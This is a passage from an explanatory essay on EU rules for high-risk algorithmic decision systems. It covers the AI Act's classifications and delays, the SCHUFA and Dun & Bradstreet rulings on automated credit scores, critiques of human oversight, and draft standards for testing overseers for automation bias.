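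| Reoffending score used by a court, prison or probation service | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit score for a consumer loan | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Fraud flag on an application for sickness benefit | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component of a medical device | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Forecast of where burglaries will occur | Not high-risk | None |

The last row leaves out the clearest example of a feedback loop, which is the use of maps that predict where burglaries are likely. The Commission reasons that the law-enforcement entries in Annex III concern risk assessments of individual people, and these maps don't identify anyone. But police can use such a map to send more patrols to one neighbourhood, and its residents may then be stopped more often than people elsewhere.

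Child-maltreatment scores are a borderline case. Annex III does not list them, although it covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services. That category might include a tool for allocating family support, but it is less likely to include one that only helps decide whom to investigate. Annex III also does not list incident databases or general forecasts based on the news.

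A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, which is exempt because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. Many of Skitka's students failed to check their gauges even though they could have. If officials likewise read only the summary, the software could influence decisions a great deal while remaining exempt.

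The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. Such guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act, but the courts ultimately decide what it means.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

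The Act covers a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit-scoring model released in early 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. Retraining it on new records might not count as a significant design change, even though retraining is how an old bias enters a new version. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

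The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. A separate requirement that the overseers of high-risk systems be competent remains.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It covers a decision that meets three conditions:

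1. Somebody or something makes a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must also have safeguards. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

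On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seemed to give companies whose systems only advise an employee. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

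The woman complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The Court of Justice answered yes, interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

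The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank how the score worked, but the bank generally wouldn't know. SCHUFA would know but would have no special duty to explain, because it hadn't made the decision. Treating the calculation of the score as a decision puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information.

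The judgment did not ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether one of the exceptions applied, including whether Germany's law on credit scoring was a valid authorisation.

### Evidence that a lender draws strongly on a score

The Court of Justice gave no percentage or test for how much reliance is enough. It accepted the German court's finding that banks nearly always refused applicants with poor scores. This is useful evidence of reliance, but it doesn't prove that the scores caused the refusals, just as judges' agreement with a risk tool doesn't prove that the tool caused their decisions.

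Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants whose scores fall below a cutoff. Without seeing the scores, loan officers at the first bank would have refused 90 of them, because most also had low incomes and unpaid debts, while officers at the second would have refused only 30. Both banks' records would show the same agreement rate, but the score would have changed most of the outcomes only at the second bank.

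Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would help separate these possibilities, much as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. If the bank refuses 85% of applicants just below the cutoff and 25% of those just above it, and the two groups are otherwise alike, falling below the cutoff raises the refusal rate by about 60 percentage points. This comparison shows the score's effect only near the cutoff. A bank could learn more by having officers judge a random sample of applications without the score and comparing their decisions with those made in the usual way.

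The bank's procedures are evidence too. Officers are probably drawing strongly on the score if they spend two minutes on a file, need a manager's approval to depart from the score and see little other information. An occasional override wouldn't change that if the bank still refuses nearly everyone with a poor score. Similarly, in April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human reviewers played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts.

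An individual applicant can rarely obtain such evidence, since the bank holds the lending records and the credit agency may not know how each bank uses its scores. The agency's legal position is also odd, because the same calculation can be an automated decision when the score goes to one bank but only information when it goes to another.

The SCHUFA test concerns how strongly a decision draws on a score, which is different from anchoring. A bank that gives a highly accurate score a weight of 0.8 may be acting sensibly, but it still draws strongly on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR protects the applicant whether or not the bank's reliance is sensible, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mainly addresses over-reliance.

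### Cases after SCHUFA

Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to the public employment service. The service had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work, and a jobseeker's group affected the help they might receive. A lower court had found that Article 22 did not apply because human advisers made the final decision. The higher court set that ruling aside because the calculation could itself be an automated decision if the advisers' choices depended heavily on it.

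In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice clarified what people can learn about a credit score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims that this explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

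Such an explanation can help someone find a wrong entry, like those behind Allegheny County's faulty scores. It is less useful for finding a skew in the training records, because each applicant sees only their own case. It also doesn't show how strongly the company relied on the score.

The right to human intervention has a weakness of its own, because a reviewer who sees the original score first may anchor on it.

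Police forces and criminal courts mostly come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule against solely automated decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the exception for contracts even where a human could have made the decision. The change would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't by itself undo the ruling that a score can count as an automated decision.

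### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on reoffending scores with Chen, set out the best-known criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight that the policies require. The promise of human oversight can also make it easier for governments to adopt a faulty algorithm, because they can blame the human overseer when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

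In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux found that the AI Act gives little guidance on making human oversight effective, even though overseers may lack the necessary skills or have bad incentives. Laux proposed building distrust of the overseers into the institution, for example by having them justify their decisions and share them with others. This would address the incentive to avoid blame better than training could.

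The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) said that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic, and warned that accepting them uncritically could harm people.

Some evidence, such as Grimon and Mills's trial of child-protection scores, suggests that Green is too pessimistic about human ability. But the trial also supports Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have predicted its result just from knowing that the teams could disagree with the score.

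The main reply to critics is that a law covering everything from loans to prisons can't specify how each overseer should work. It can set a general duty and leave the details to technical standards, while deployers provide the training, time and authority that suit their own offices. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to have met the corresponding requirement, so the strength of this reply depends on what the standards contain.

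### Testing the overseers

The harmonised standards are late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have them ready by the end of 2026. A year later, only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The standard on human oversight is still a draft, on which the public could comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". This goes further than Article 14, which mentions awareness of this bias but not testing for it. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, training material and, for systems that identify people remotely, ways to keep reviewers independent. But the clauses on awareness and testing share a page with the start of the next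 topic, which leaves little room to specify how large a test should be or what result would count as a pass.

Choosing a test for human oversight is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. A checklist could confirm that the screen has an override button and that staff attended a course. Skitka's students would have met many of its requirements, since they knew that their aid could fail.

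An experiment would also have to count the correct answers that overseers overturn, not just the errors they catch. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 test cases, and the overseers correct four of its ten errors but overturn nine of its correct answers. The final decisions are right in 90 + 4 − 9 = 85 cases, so the overseers caught 40% of the errors but made the overall result worse. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each kind of mistake causes, but a test that reported only the 40% would hide the drop in accuracy. A comparison group working without the tool would show whether people needed it.

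The draft is written mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, but deployers control much of what makes oversight fail. A provider might test a score on volunteers who have ten minutes per case and face no consequences for mistakes. A court might then use it in five-minute hearings, with judges who fear blame for releasing the wrong person. Article 26 requires the court to assign competent overseers and support them, but it doesn't require a new test under those conditions, and it lets deployers organise oversight as they choose within the provider's instructions.
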